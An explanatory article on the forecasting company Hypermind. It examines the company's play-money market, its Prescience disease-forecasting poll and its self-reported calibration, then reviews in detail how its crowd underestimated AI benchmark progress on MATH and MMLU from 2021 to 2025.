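# Hypermind's forecasting record on AI and technology

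## What is Hypermind and how does it produce a forecast?

Hypermind is a forecasting company with offices in New York and Paris. It asks large groups of people questions about the future, mostly on politics and the economy, and turns their answers into probabilities for governments, companies and think tanks. Hypermind writes in *Accurate forecasting with Collective Intelligence* that its forecasts "almost perfectly match the observed frequency of events". In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, its chief executive, Emile Servan-Schreiber (2026), put the average gap between forecast and frequency at under one percentage point. Yet when Jacob Steinhardt (2023), a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, compared five sets of forecasts about progress in AI in *AI forecasting two years in*, Hypermind's came last.

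The two results are compatible because they come from different forecasting formats. The near-perfect figure comes from Hypermind's prediction market, where people trade shares in events, most of them political. The AI forecasts come from a separate contest that Steinhardt's group commissioned in 2021, in which people drew probability curves over future test scores. Hypermind also runs a third format, a kind of poll. Each format combines individual opinions into a forecast differently, so a good record in one is only indirect evidence about the others.

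### The company

Servan-Schreiber and Maurice Balick started the business in 2000 as NewsFutures, a prediction market that ran first in France and then for a few years on USA Today's website. Servan-Schreiber has a doctorate in cognitive science from Carnegie Mellon and worked as an AI engineer in the 1990s. In Agenda Pública's *Can a citizen network predict the future of war better than the CIA?* (2026), he says an article he came across while working as a science journalist gave him the idea that people connected through the web might together see further ahead than any one of them.

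According to Hypermind's own history, *Passionate about crowd forecasting and collective intelligence*, NewsFutures became Lumenogic in 2010. Two years later Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania invited Lumenogic into the Good Judgment Project. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded the project to find out how well members of the public could forecast geopolitical events and how best to combine their forecasts. The project also identified "superforecasters", a small group of people who forecast well across many subjects. In 2014 Lumenogic launched a new public market called Hypermind, and the company later took that name. In 2017 it joined the defence contractor Raytheon BBN and others in another IARPA programme, on combining human and machine forecasts.

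In *Forecasting the evolution of artificial intelligence*, a 2021 ActuIA interview, Servan-Schreiber said that the company also uses its public market to recruit for a panel of several hundred proven forecasters, whom clients can consult. People who speak of Hypermind's superforecasters usually mean this panel, though the company selects its members itself.

### The play-money market

In the market, a share in an outcome pays 100 units of play money if the outcome occurs and nothing if it does not. Suppose the share trades at 67. A trader who thinks the event has an 80% chance expects a share to return 80 units on average, a gain of 13, and so has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% has a reason to sell, which pushes it down. Trading thus combines their opinions into a price that one can read as the crowd's probability, here about two chances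 in three, without Hypermind needing a formula to combine them.

Every trader starts with the same amount of credit and cannot top it up. Traders who forecast badly run low on credit and lose the power to move prices, while those who forecast well can place larger bets, so the market in effect weights people by their track record. On a real-money exchange, by contrast, a poor forecaster with a large bank account can keep depositing money and moving prices.

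The best traders share yearly cash prizes of a few thousand euros, in proportion to their play-money profits. The 2026 analysis covers 1,141 markets that ran between May 2014 and July 2026. Servan-Schreiber gives the total prize money for these markets as 72,000 euros, or roughly 6,000 euros a year and 63 euros per market. Prizes this small probably don't explain most of the effort behind nearly a million trades. In the interview with Agenda Pública, Servan-Schreiber also lists recognition, companionship and interest in the subject as motives.

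In some Hypermind markets, which the company calls linear markets, the price represents a quantity rather than a probability, such as a candidate's share of the vote. The 2026 accuracy figures exclude linear markets and cover only markets in which a single outcome wins the whole payout.

### The Prescience prediction poll

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security chose a prediction poll when they wanted public health professionals to forecast disease outbreaks in 2019 and 2020, because trading is an awkward way to express an opinion for anyone who has never done it. They used Prescience, the platform Hypermind had developed through its IARPA work. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*.

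Participants assign a probability to each possible answer, and the software makes the numbers add up to 100%. They can change their forecasts whenever they like. An algorithm then combines the forecasts in four steps:

1. It gives more weight to people who have been accurate in the past and who update often.
2. It keeps only the most recent 30% of the forecasts and discards the rest.
3. It takes the weighted average of those that remain.
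4. It pushes that average towards 0 or 1, a step known as extremizing.

The second step excludes most forecasts, on the reasoning that old ones miss recent news. An average question in the Johns Hopkins project drew 92 participants, so if each had one current forecast, about 28 would count on a given day.

When people hold different evidence, the average of their forecasts is too cautious, and extremizing corrects for this. Suppose five people each hold a different piece of evidence that an event will happen, and each says 70%. The average is 70%, but a person who had all five pieces would be more confident. Sell and colleagues describe the step without giving a formula. A common one replaces the probability p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is greater than 1. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes about 84%. But if the five people all read the same newspaper article, they hold one piece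 of evidence between them, and 84% is overconfident.

Prescience shows participants a crowd forecast only after they have made their first forecast on a question, so it doesn't influence that first forecast. The crowd forecast they see is a plain average of the most recent 30% of forecasts, without the weights or the extremizing. To determine prizes, the platform compared each participant's score on a question every day with the median score of the other participants. Participants who had not yet forecast a question received the median score, so they neither gained nor lost. This gave them a reason to forecast as soon as they thought they could beat the median.

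Sell and colleagues cite large head-to-head comparisons on geopolitical questions in which polls of this type were as accurate as markets. Servan-Schreiber was among the researchers who ran them. These results are a reason to take Prescience seriously, but they apply to the full algorithm, including its weights and extremizing, and don't necessarily carry over to every contest that uses Hypermind's software.

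### The benchmark contest

In the benchmark contest, which Hypermind ran under the name Arising Intelligence, forecasters had to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Two of the tests involved images and video. The other two, MATH and MMLU, have received most of the attention since.

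MATH is a collection of competition mathematics problems for which a model has to produce the answer itself, with no options to choose from. The best score was 6.9% when the contest opened in August 2021, and by the start of 2025 it had reached 94.8%, the figure at which Metaculus, a crowd-forecasting website, settled a question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*

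MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%.

A test score can take any value in a range, so each forecaster submitted a probability distribution instead of a single probability. The distribution is a curve that is higher over the scores the forecaster finds more likely. Anyone who signed up could take part, so the contest's crowd was not necessarily the company's vetted panel.

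How did Hypermind merge the curves into one? The rule does not seem to have been made public. Steinhardt took the crowd's forecasts from Hypermind's dashboard, and neither of his two reviews explains how the dashboard arrived at them. The closest documented method belongs to a different contest, on AI at the 2030 horizon, which Hypermind ran earlier in 2021. (The company held more than one AI contest that year. ActuIA's *Hypermind launches major forecasting competition on AI progress to 2023* describes one with 26 questions and funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, months before Steinhardt's began.)

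In the 2030 contest described in *Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021), each user set the peak, width and lopsidedness of a probability curve. Servan-Schreiber and Balick divided the range of possible values into a few hundred narrow bins, added up everyone's probability in each bin, and rescaled the total to 100%, which gives a plain average of all the curves. They mention weighting people by past success only as an option.

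They then went a step further. Users also had to predict what the crowd's curve would look like, and the algorithm raised the probability of values that turned out to be more popular than people expected. In symbols, the adjusted weight of bin i is

V(i) = f(i) × Σ m(j|i) / m(i|j), summed over all other bins j.

Here f(i) is the crowd's probability for bin i, and m(j|i) is the crowd's probability for bin j as predicted by people who favour i. The weight of i rises when its supporters know that many others favour j, while the supporters of j expect almost no one to favour i. The idea is that people who know they hold a minority view may have information that the majority lacks.

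This adjustment is useful when the answer will not be known for a decade. Steinhardt's questions had answers every June, so the adjustment was less necessary and the benchmark contest more likely used a plain average of the curves, though this is a guess.

If the crowd's curve is an average of the individual forecasters' curves, its width depends on how uncertain each forecaster is and how much they disagree. For example, if two forecasters' curves each have a standard deviation of 5 points, one centred on a score of 20% and the other on 30%, the averaged curve is centred on 25% and has a standard deviation of about 7 points. When forecasters agree, the crowd's curve is no wider than their own, so anything that makes the individual curves too narrow, such as the limit on width in Hypermind's interface, makes the crowd's curve too narrow as well.

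### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared error of the forecast, so lower is better. Hypermind uses the version that runs from 0 to 2, which adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes. If the answer is yes, a forecast of 80% for "yes" and 20% for "no" is off by 0.2 on each side and scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the answer is no, it is off by 0.8 on each side and scores 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Some platforms count only the "yes" side, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same forecast scores 0.04 or 0.64 there, so scores on the two scales aren't directly comparable.

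Forecasters get the best (lowest) score on average by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.32 on the 0-to-2 scale, while one who says 95% will average about 0.37 and one who says 60% will average 0.40. For a question that stays open for months, Hypermind scores the forecast every day and takes the mean, so being right earlier improves the score.

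Some questions are harder than others, partly because they have more possible answers. A forecaster who knows nothing and gives every outcome equal probability gets a Brier score of 0.50 with two outcomes and 0.75 with four. The skill score adjusts for this difference. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the equal-probability score, so an average Brier score of 0.32 on yes/no questions is a skill score of 36%. A skill score of zero means the forecaster did no better than equal probabilities.

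A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise at every other probability. To measure calibration, analysts sort forecasts into bins by probability and compare the probability in each bin with the share of events that happened. If events forecast at 20% happen 23% of the time, and those forecast at 70% happen 66% of the time, the gaps are 3 and 4 points. The calibration error is the average gap, which is 3.5 points if both bins count equally.

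A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give us little useful information. If it rains in a town on 60 days out of 200, one forecaster could say "30%" every morning. Another could say "90%" on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and "10%" on the other 150, 15 of which are wet. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second helps people tell which days are likely to be wet. On the 0-to-2 Brier scale, where lower is better, the first scores 0.42 and the second 0.18.

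A forecaster can also be calibrated without showing any skill on questions with several possible answers. Someone who gives each candidate a 25% chance in every four-candidate election will be calibrated, since one candidate in four wins, but will have a skill score of zero. Hypermind's calibration figure therefore needs a Brier or skill score beside it.

For curves over a range, such as those in the benchmark contest, the simplest check uses the 90% interval, which leaves 5% of the probability below it and 5% above. The forecaster expects the result to fall inside this interval nine times in ten. For example, a bell-shaped curve centred on a score of 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, has a 90% interval from about 32% to 48%, so a result of 45% would fall inside it and 55% well outside. As with calibration, passing this check is not enough to make a forecast useful, because an interval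 as wide as 0% to 100% always contains the result.

One miss is weak evidence that a forecaster's intervals are wrong. Even if the intervals are exactly right, the forecaster will miss at least one of four independent questions about 34% of the time, and two or more about 5% of the time. AI test scores are not independent, since one strong new model can raise several of them at once, so even two misses in the same year are weaker evidence than the 5% suggests. Misses that recur in later years, on the same tests and in the same direction, are harder to explain by chance.

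## How accurate has Hypermind been on politics, economics and disease?

The largest body of evidence on Hypermind's accuracy is Servan-Schreiber's July 2026 study of 981,180 trades in 1,141 of the company's play-money markets. About 70% of these markets were on elections and geopolitics, and 21% were on economics and business. The company was assessing itself, but it published the price of every trade and the winning outcomes, so outsiders can check the results.

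Doing so requires some judgement calls. Candidates enter and leave a race while a market is open, and Servan-Schreiber had to infer these changes from the prices. For example, if an outcome's price fell to 2 or less and it never traded again, he usually treated it as closed.

### Calibration in the market

Servan-Schreiber sorted the trades by price into bins 5 percentage points wide. Some markets attract far more trades than others, so he gave every market the same total weight, divided among its trades.

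The calibration error was 0.96 points. With bins only 1 point wide it was 1.45 points, partly because narrower bins contain fewer trades, so luck affects them more. On either measure, outcomes priced at 70 have happened about 70% of the time. Servan-Schreiber (2026) claimed "99.4% accuracy" for the market's calibration in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, a newspaper column published two weeks before the study. That implies an error of 0.6 points, smaller than any figure for Hypermind in the study.

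The study doesn't report calibration by subject, and an average like this can hide errors that cancel out. If events priced at 70 happened 75% of the time in politics and 65% of the time in another subject with equal weight, the bin would look perfectly calibrated.

### Brier scores in the market

The next table shows average Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, with every market counting equally. The last column gives the share of markets in which the eventual winner was the favourite for more than half the time.

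| Type of market | Number | Hypermind | Equal probabilities | Skill score | Winner mostly favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes | 694 | 0.249 | 0.500 | 50.2% | 84.1% |
| Three or more | 447 | 0.435 | 0.703 | 38.4% | 67.6% |
| All | 1,141 | 0.322 | 0.580 | 45.6% | 77.7% |

A score of 0.249 is roughly what a forecaster would get by always giving one side an 85% chance and being right 85% of the time. That shows considerable skill, especially as many of the questions stayed open for months or years. The market showed less skill on questions with more possible outcomes.

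The published overall skill score of 45.6% is slightly too high. Applying the study's own formula to 0.322 and 0.580 gives 44.5%. The published figure matches an average of the two groups' skill scores, weighted by the number of markets in each. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

### Could the market have scored well by favouring "no"?

Servan-Schreiber argues that Hypermind's results can't be explained by a habit of leaning towards "no". That habit can make a forecaster look skilful, because many questions ask whether something will change by a certain date, and usually it doesn't. About three quarters of Hypermind's two-outcome markets were yes/no questions, and 62% of those resolved "no". Hypermind scored 0.222, where lower scores are better. Giving both outcomes equal probabilities would have scored 0.500, and being certain of "no" every time would have scored 0.767.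 Servan-Schreiber takes this as a sign that the questions were contested.

But a forecaster who always predicts "no" with certainty is a weak benchmark. On the 0-to-2 scale, a certain forecast scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, so this forecaster beats equal probabilities only if more than 75% of questions resolve "no". Its bad score means that the share was below 75%, which we already knew.

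A fairer comparison is with a forecaster who leans towards "no" without being certain. Someone who gave "no" a 62% chance on every question would have scored 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.471. Hypermind's 0.222 is less than half of that, which supports Servan-Schreiber's conclusion that the market did more than favour the status quo. Nobody knew in 2014 that 62% of the questions would resolve "no", but any fixed forecast between 50% and 74% for "no" would have scored between 0.471 and 0.500.

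The claim that the questions were contested is harder to accept, because 62 obvious noes and 38 obvious yeses would produce the same split. To find out how hard the questions were, we need to know how other forecasters did on them.

### Comparison with Polymarket and Kalshi

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest real-money prediction markets, have listed very few of the same questions as Hypermind. Servan-Schreiber therefore used data from Brier.fyi, an independent website that matches similar questions across platforms. The site had 259 Polymarket markets and 183 Kalshi markets with close matches on at least one other platform, though not necessarily on Hypermind.

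The comparison scores each market's price halfway through its life on the 0-to-1 Brier scale. Hypermind scored 0.119, Polymarket 0.165 and Kalshi 0.199. Both exchanges did worst on sports, which Hypermind hardly covers. When Servan-Schreiber recalculated their scores using Hypermind's mix of topics, Polymarket's improved to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151. He concludes only that Hypermind is probably about as accurate as the exchanges.

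That caution is justified because questions on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares several forecasters on the same state contests in the last month of the 2024 US presidential race. Polymarket's average score was about three times as high in Michigan (0.250) as in Arizona (0.084). Within any one state, the bookmakers' score was only 5% to 21% higher than Polymarket's. Scores varied far more by state than between these two forecasters, so a somewhat easier set of questions could account for Hypermind's whole lead.

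The study's method of counting outcomes could also make Hypermind look more accurate than it is. For this comparison, Servan-Schreiber treated each outcome of a multi-outcome market as a separate yes/no question, which gave 3,371 outcomes. This method makes it easy to score well on long shots. Someone who knows nothing about a ten-candidate race can give each candidate a 10% chance and score 0.09. Still, the method probably explains little of Hypermind's lead, since its two-outcome markets alone average about 0.125 on the same scale over their lifetimes.

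To measure calibration, Servan-Schreiber used the exchanges' full histories, with 9,222 markets on Polymarket and 347,373 on Kalshi. The calibration error at the halfway point was 1.8 points for Hypermind, 2.0 for Polymarket and 1.6 for Kalshi. He sees no need to match the questions when comparing calibration, because he considers it "an intrinsic property of the platform itself".

The developer wasabipesto, who built Brier.fyi and its predecessor, Calibration City, disagrees. He or she writes in *Calibration City* that it is "unfair to calculate the calibration score of each platform and compare them directly", because some platforms create dozens of near-identical short-term questions every day. On Kalshi, for example, about 88% of markets fall in the bin from 45% to 50%, and without that bin the platform's calibration error drops from 1.6 points to 0.7.

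There is also direct evidence that calibration varies with the type of question. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices a month or more before a market ended were generally too close to 50%, so a contract trading at 70 cents had about a 75% chance of paying out. This bias was especially strong in political prices on both exchanges. Kalshi's weather prices, however, were too extreme in the final hours. These results may make Hypermind's small error on long-running, mostly political questions more impressive, but they also mean that we can't assume the same error on other subjects.

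Servan-Schreiber also argues that Hypermind can't be distinguished from a perfectly calibrated forecaster, because its calibration error is within the margin of error for its sample size, while the exchanges have larger samples and errors too big to be luck. This is true, but it doesn't show that Hypermind is better calibrated. A coin that lands heads 5,200 times in 10,000 is demonstrably biased, but one that lands heads 6 times in 10 could easily be more biased. Hypermind's 3,371 outcomes come to about 170 per bin, few enough for luck alone to shift a bin by a couple of points, so a real error of a point or so could go unnoticed.

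### Elections where others forecast the same result

Hypermind's market can be compared directly with other forecasters on a few elections, including the 2014 US midterms, when it covered control of the Senate and five state races. *Prediction market beats midterm-election statistical models* (Servan-Schreiber, 2014) compared the market's final prices with the final forecasts of seven statistical models, including those of the New York Times and FiveThirtyEight. Hypermind had a better Brier score than six of the seven. This comparison seems to be the basis of *Hypermind vs. Big Data*, a 2015 conference paper by Servan-Schreiber and Pavel Atanasov that Hypermind lists among its research.

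The slides for the comparison, *Comparative Results of Hypermind vs Models Predicting 2014 U.S. Midterm Elections* (Servan-Schreiber, 2014), show the scores in charts without printing the values. Servan-Schreiber says he chose the five races because they were the most undecided according to the models and pundits. This made the test demanding, and Hypermind's prices were a day older than the models' forecasts, which if anything put Hypermind at a disadvantage. But the comparison covered only six questions, and they were closely linked. The state races helped decide who controlled the Senate, and a polling error in one party's favour would have affected most of the questions at once.

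Nearly everyone did badly on the 2016 US presidential election. Atanasov and Regina Joseph compared final forecasts on the 0-to-1 scale in Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016). The two best results were 0.56 for Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, and 0.61 for Hypermind. A coin flip would have scored better, at 0.25. Hypermind's score corresponds to giving Donald Trump about a 22% chance, and the forecasts that ranked below it were more confident of a Clinton victory. Atanasov and Joseph warn against drawing broad conclusions from a single election.

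In his 2026 column, Servan-Schreiber also compares Hypermind with two real-money markets, PredictIt and Betfair, on four votes: the Brexit referendum, Trump's nomination, Trump's election and Emmanuel Macron's election. Hypermind was the most accurate on all four, by an average of 16% over PredictIt and 17% over Betfair. The comparison is like for like, but he selected the votes as examples of events that were hard to predict. A market that is merely more cautious about favourites will look more accurate when favourites lose and less accurate when they win, which is more common.

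### The disease poll

The evidence on disease comes from a different format, a prediction poll called Prescience that Hypermind ran for Johns Hopkins. Between January 2019 and March 2020, 562 people forecast 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many US states would report high levels of flu or how far Ebola would spread. Sell and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.238, compared with 0.460 for giving every answer equal probability, a skill score of 48%. The crowd did worse than that baseline on only six questions.

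The 0.238 and the market's 0.322 aren't comparable, even though both are on the 0-to-2 scale. Three quarters of the disease questions asked people to choose between ranges, such as 21–100 cases or 101–300, and for these Sell and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that penalizes forecasts less when they are close to the right range.

The most informative result is how much Prescience improved accuracy by combining forecasts. On the 54 questions added after Hypermind's own forecasters were invited, the median participant scored 0.465, the same as assigning equal probabilities to every outcome. A plain average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and only six individuals beat it. Averaging only the most recent 30% of forecasts scored 0.276. The full algorithm, which adds the weights and the extremizing, scored 0.245, and no individual did better.

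The full algorithm improved on the plain average by about a quarter, and most of that gain came from discarding old forecasts. The benchmark contest on AI probably used a plain average, so its forecasts would not have had this improvement.

Hypermind's vetted forecasters made up 132 of the 562 participants (23%) but took five of the final top ten places. Only a handful of the 132 worked in health, including the overall winner, a public health professional. This is some evidence that the company's selection process finds people who can forecast outside their own field.

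The average question stayed open for 47 days, and half were open for about a month or less. On the typical question, the right answer became the crowd's lasting favourite 42% of the way through. This gives useful warning in an epidemic, but it is little evidence of how accurate forecasts are one to four years ahead, as the AI contest required.

Sell and colleagues also say that several questions should have offered higher ranges, because the organisers had underestimated how large the numbers might get. Forecasters can't put probability on an outcome that isn't on the list, and the same problem can arise with any quantity that grows fast. The study appeared in a scientific journal, but its data are not public, and two of its authors, Balick and Servan-Schreiber, worked for Hypermind.

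### How much of the record concerns technology?

Science, technology and health together account for 4% of the 1,141 markets in the 2026 study, or about 46. The study does not report how many of these were about AI. It also gives no separate score for this group or for economics, although the roughly 240 economics markets would be enough for a meaningful score.

The exchanges' results show that a platform's record on politics is a poor guide to its record on technology, which is why a separate score would matter. At the halfway point, on the 0-to-1 scale, Polymarket scored 0.103 on science, technology and health and 0.163 on elections and geopolitics. Kalshi showed the opposite pattern, with 0.192 on the first group and 0.161 on the second.

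A group of 46 markets is also too small to have much effect on the overall score. If Hypermind had shown no skill on these markets and had scored 0.580, the same as equal probabilities across the whole study, the other 1,095 markets would need to average 0.311 to produce the published 0.322.

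## How well did Hypermind forecast AI progress?

Hypermind's crowd greatly underestimated AI progress on MATH in 2022 and on MMLU in 2022 and 2023. Its other three scored forecasts were reasonable. All six forecasts come from the benchmark contest, not the play-money market.

### How the contest worked

Steinhardt introduced the contest in August 2021 in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, a post on his blog, Bounded Regret. Open Philanthropy paid for the contest. Four of its six questions were about scores on tests: MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 and adversarial CIFAR-10. Something Something v2 measures how well a program recognises what happens in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures how well a program recognises small photographs subtly altered to fool it. The other two questions were about how much computing power countries and organisations would use for AI.

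Each question had 60 to 70 participants and $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four June deadlines from 2022 to 2025. According to *AI forecasting one year in*, forecasting closed at the end of September 2021, so even the forecasts for June 2022 were made at least nine months ahead.

The rules for what counted as a score were fairly loose. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a question designed to have the same answers as Hypermind's, quotes the rules for MMLU. A result had to appear in a paper or an official announcement from an AI lab, and the developers must not have trained the model specifically on MMLU data. They did not have to release the model.

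### The 2022 results

The table compares the crowd's central forecasts with the best scores at the end of June 2022.

| Test | Forecast | Result | Difference (points) | Inside 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |

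The MATH result was about four times the forecast. In 2023, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper noted on their blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the crowd had considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

If the questions are independent, a calibrated forecaster would have only about a 5% chance of missing two or more out of four (1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³).

But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so they were not independent. Minerva, the Google model that set the MATH record, also beat DeepMind's Chinchilla, the MMLU record holder, by 20 points on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects. In the extreme case where the MATH and MMLU forecasts always hit or miss together, the chance of two or more misses rises to about 11%. The number of misses is therefore only moderate evidence of bad calibration, and the size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence.

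The crowd was also unlucky with the date. Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the best score that counted would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the timing affected only the first of the four forecast dates. The crowd's 2021 forecasts for MATH were 21% for June 2023 and 31% for June 2024, and Minerva had already passed both.

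DeepMind's Gopher reached 60.0% on MMLU in December 2021, already above the crowd's forecast for June 2022. Another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, set the record in March 2022, so the timing of the June deadline doesn't explain the miss.

### The 2023 results

Forecasters could submit new predictions until 14 August 2022, and by then they had seen the first results. In July the crowd's median forecast for MATH in June 2023 was 64.1%, three times what it had forecast a year earlier. The actual result was 69.6%, which was within the crowd's range.

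The crowd also underestimated progress on MMLU. Its median forecast in July was 72.5%, but OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far above the predicted range.

This miss is more telling than those of 2022, because Steinhardt had called the forecast too low at the time. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), he worked out what a model with the strengths of both Chinchilla and Minerva would score. On the science and mathematics subjects, which are 19 of MMLU's 57, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. Using Minerva's results for those subjects would raise Chinchilla's overall score by 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, from 67.5% to 74.2%. The crowd expected a lower score than this, even after another year of research.

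Past progress also suggested a higher number. Steinhardt estimated that the record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, which would have taken it to about 82% by June 2023. Google's Flan-PaLM passed the crowd's median as early as October 2022, with a score of 75.2%.

Over the two years, three of the six scored forecasts missed. All three were on tests of language models and were too low. A calibrated forecaster would miss three or more of six independent questions less than 2% of the time, but these six were related, so the true probability is higher.

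### What happened in 2024 and 2025?

Neither Hypermind nor Steinhardt seems to have published a review of the last two rounds. We can still compare the crowd's original 2021 forecasts for MATH with the actual results.

| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | probably just over 90% |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

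The figure for 2024 is the least certain. In March 2025, Metaculus showed an undated figure of 91.1% beside its version of the MATH question. *AI's bewildering rate of change*, a post on a personal website from 11 July 2024, also put the best score above 90%. The figure for 2025 comes from Barnett's Metaculus question, which settled on 1 January 2025. Since a record can't fall, the record in June was at least as high.

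The crowd's range for 2025 was roughly 40% to 60%, so the result was at least 34 points above the top of it. That error applies only to a forecast made four years ahead. The crowd's later forecasts may have been much better, as the jump from 21% to 64.1% for 2023 suggests.

The best MMLU score as of June 2024 was at least GPT-4's 86.4%, and by 2025 the leading models were scoring above 90%. Metaculus's copies of the two questions, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), closed in June 2025 and were still unresolved that autumn. Tool use may complicate the MATH question. In August 2023 a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, and commenters on Steinhardt's work disagreed about whether such a result should count.

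Steinhardt left the two computing-power questions out of his first review, and their outcomes don't seem to be public. One compared the largest AI experiments in the United States and China. The largest American experiment was about six times larger than the largest Chinese one in 2021, but the crowd expected China to be ahead by 2025. If the United States still led in June 2025, as seems likely, the crowd was wrong about which country would be ahead. The other question depended on how fast the computing power used in the largest experiments would grow. The crowd expected it to keep doubling about every three and a half months.

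### Were the prizes too small?

Steinhardt raised the possibility that the forecasters had too little incentive to try. Sharing $5,000 among 60 to 70 people over four dates gives each person about $20 per forecast. The organisers reserved most of the money for later years, so only $3,000 of the $30,000 total was for 2022, which is less than $8 per person for each question.

Hypermind's play-money market has forecast politics well even though it pays out only about 63 euros per market. Its traders may follow politics for its own sake, while few of them follow AI test scores.

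Steinhardt also tried paying more. He paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. They thought there was only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022. This is only one forecast, but it suggests that larger prizes would not have prevented the MATH miss.

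### Did the software make the forecasts too narrow?

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecaster could make a curve. Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety who entered the contest, complained about this in 2021, before any results were in. He said the limits differed between questions for no clear reason and made both his forecasts and the crowd's too narrow.

The upper end of a bell curve's 90% interval is 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. For that interval to include the 2022 MMLU result, a curve centred on 57.1% needed a standard deviation of at least 6.3 points, which is a reasonable width. To include the MATH result, a curve centred on 12.7% needed a standard deviation of 23 points, which would put more than a quarter of its probability on scores below zero.

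Lifland's comments on *AI forecasting one year in* are consistent with this. He gave a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps the crowd's too. On MATH, he had not used the full width available. He would have liked to combine several curves to give high scores more weight, but he was 90% sure that the 50.3% result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

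The limits may therefore explain the 2022 MMLU miss, but they can't explain why the central forecasts were so low. The software also displayed the current record beside each question, and one participant suspected that this may have drawn poorly informed forecasters towards that record.

### Did the crowd know too little about AI?

Anyone could enter the contest, whether or not they knew much about machine learning. Steinhardt later said the forecasters he got from Hypermind didn't seem very good at AI questions, or else weren't trying hard enough.

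In 2021, however, people who knew more about AI did no better. Steinhardt was surprised that the crowd expected MATH scores above 50% by 2025, and wrote that he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. He said he would be "super-impressed" by a score of 80%. His own forecast would have been worse than Hypermind's, but he trusted the crowd over himself and raised his expectations.

Steinhardt thinks the typical machine learning researcher expected even less progress than he did. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it, because hardly any researchers had recorded their predictions. He mentions at least one person who told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

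Lifland, who follows AI closely, also predicted slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. According to his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), he still finished 70th out of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly better than average. He missed badly on two questions, so he could have finished in the middle only if many others had missed badly too.

Lifland thinks he made two avoidable mistakes in forecasting MATH scores. He underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had drawn attention to the field. He also gave too little weight to how quickly AI had improved on earlier language tests. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, AI overtook humans about a year and a half after the test came out. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within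 a year. Both examples were available in 2021 and were a good reason to give a MATH score of 50% more than a tiny chance, though not to make it the central forecast.

Nuño Sempere, another member of Samotsvety, suggests a more general cause in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023). He writes that forecasters may have adapted to a long period of comparative technological stagnation. Someone who always predicts little change will have a good record in quiet years but be badly wrong when something does change. This explanation would fit a crowd trained mostly on politics, although nobody has tested it on Hypermind's forecasters.

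### Were the forecasts out of date?

The 2022 round was designed to close forecasting in September, so forecasters could not respond to Gopher in December or Chinchilla in March. If they could have updated in the spring, they would have known the final MMLU score three months in advance. Updating then would have made no difference on MATH, because Minerva appeared on the last day.

One participant asked whether the crowd's forecast for 2023 still included predictions from 2021 that people had never revised. There seems to be no public answer. If many people had left their old MATH forecasts unchanged, much of the crowd's curve would have stayed near 21%. Steinhardt describes the curve as relatively narrow, and its median was 64.1%, so it probably included few old forecasts. Old forecasts would be harder to spot on MMLU, where the crowd's expectations had changed less, and they could account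 for a few points of the 14-point gap between the median and the result.

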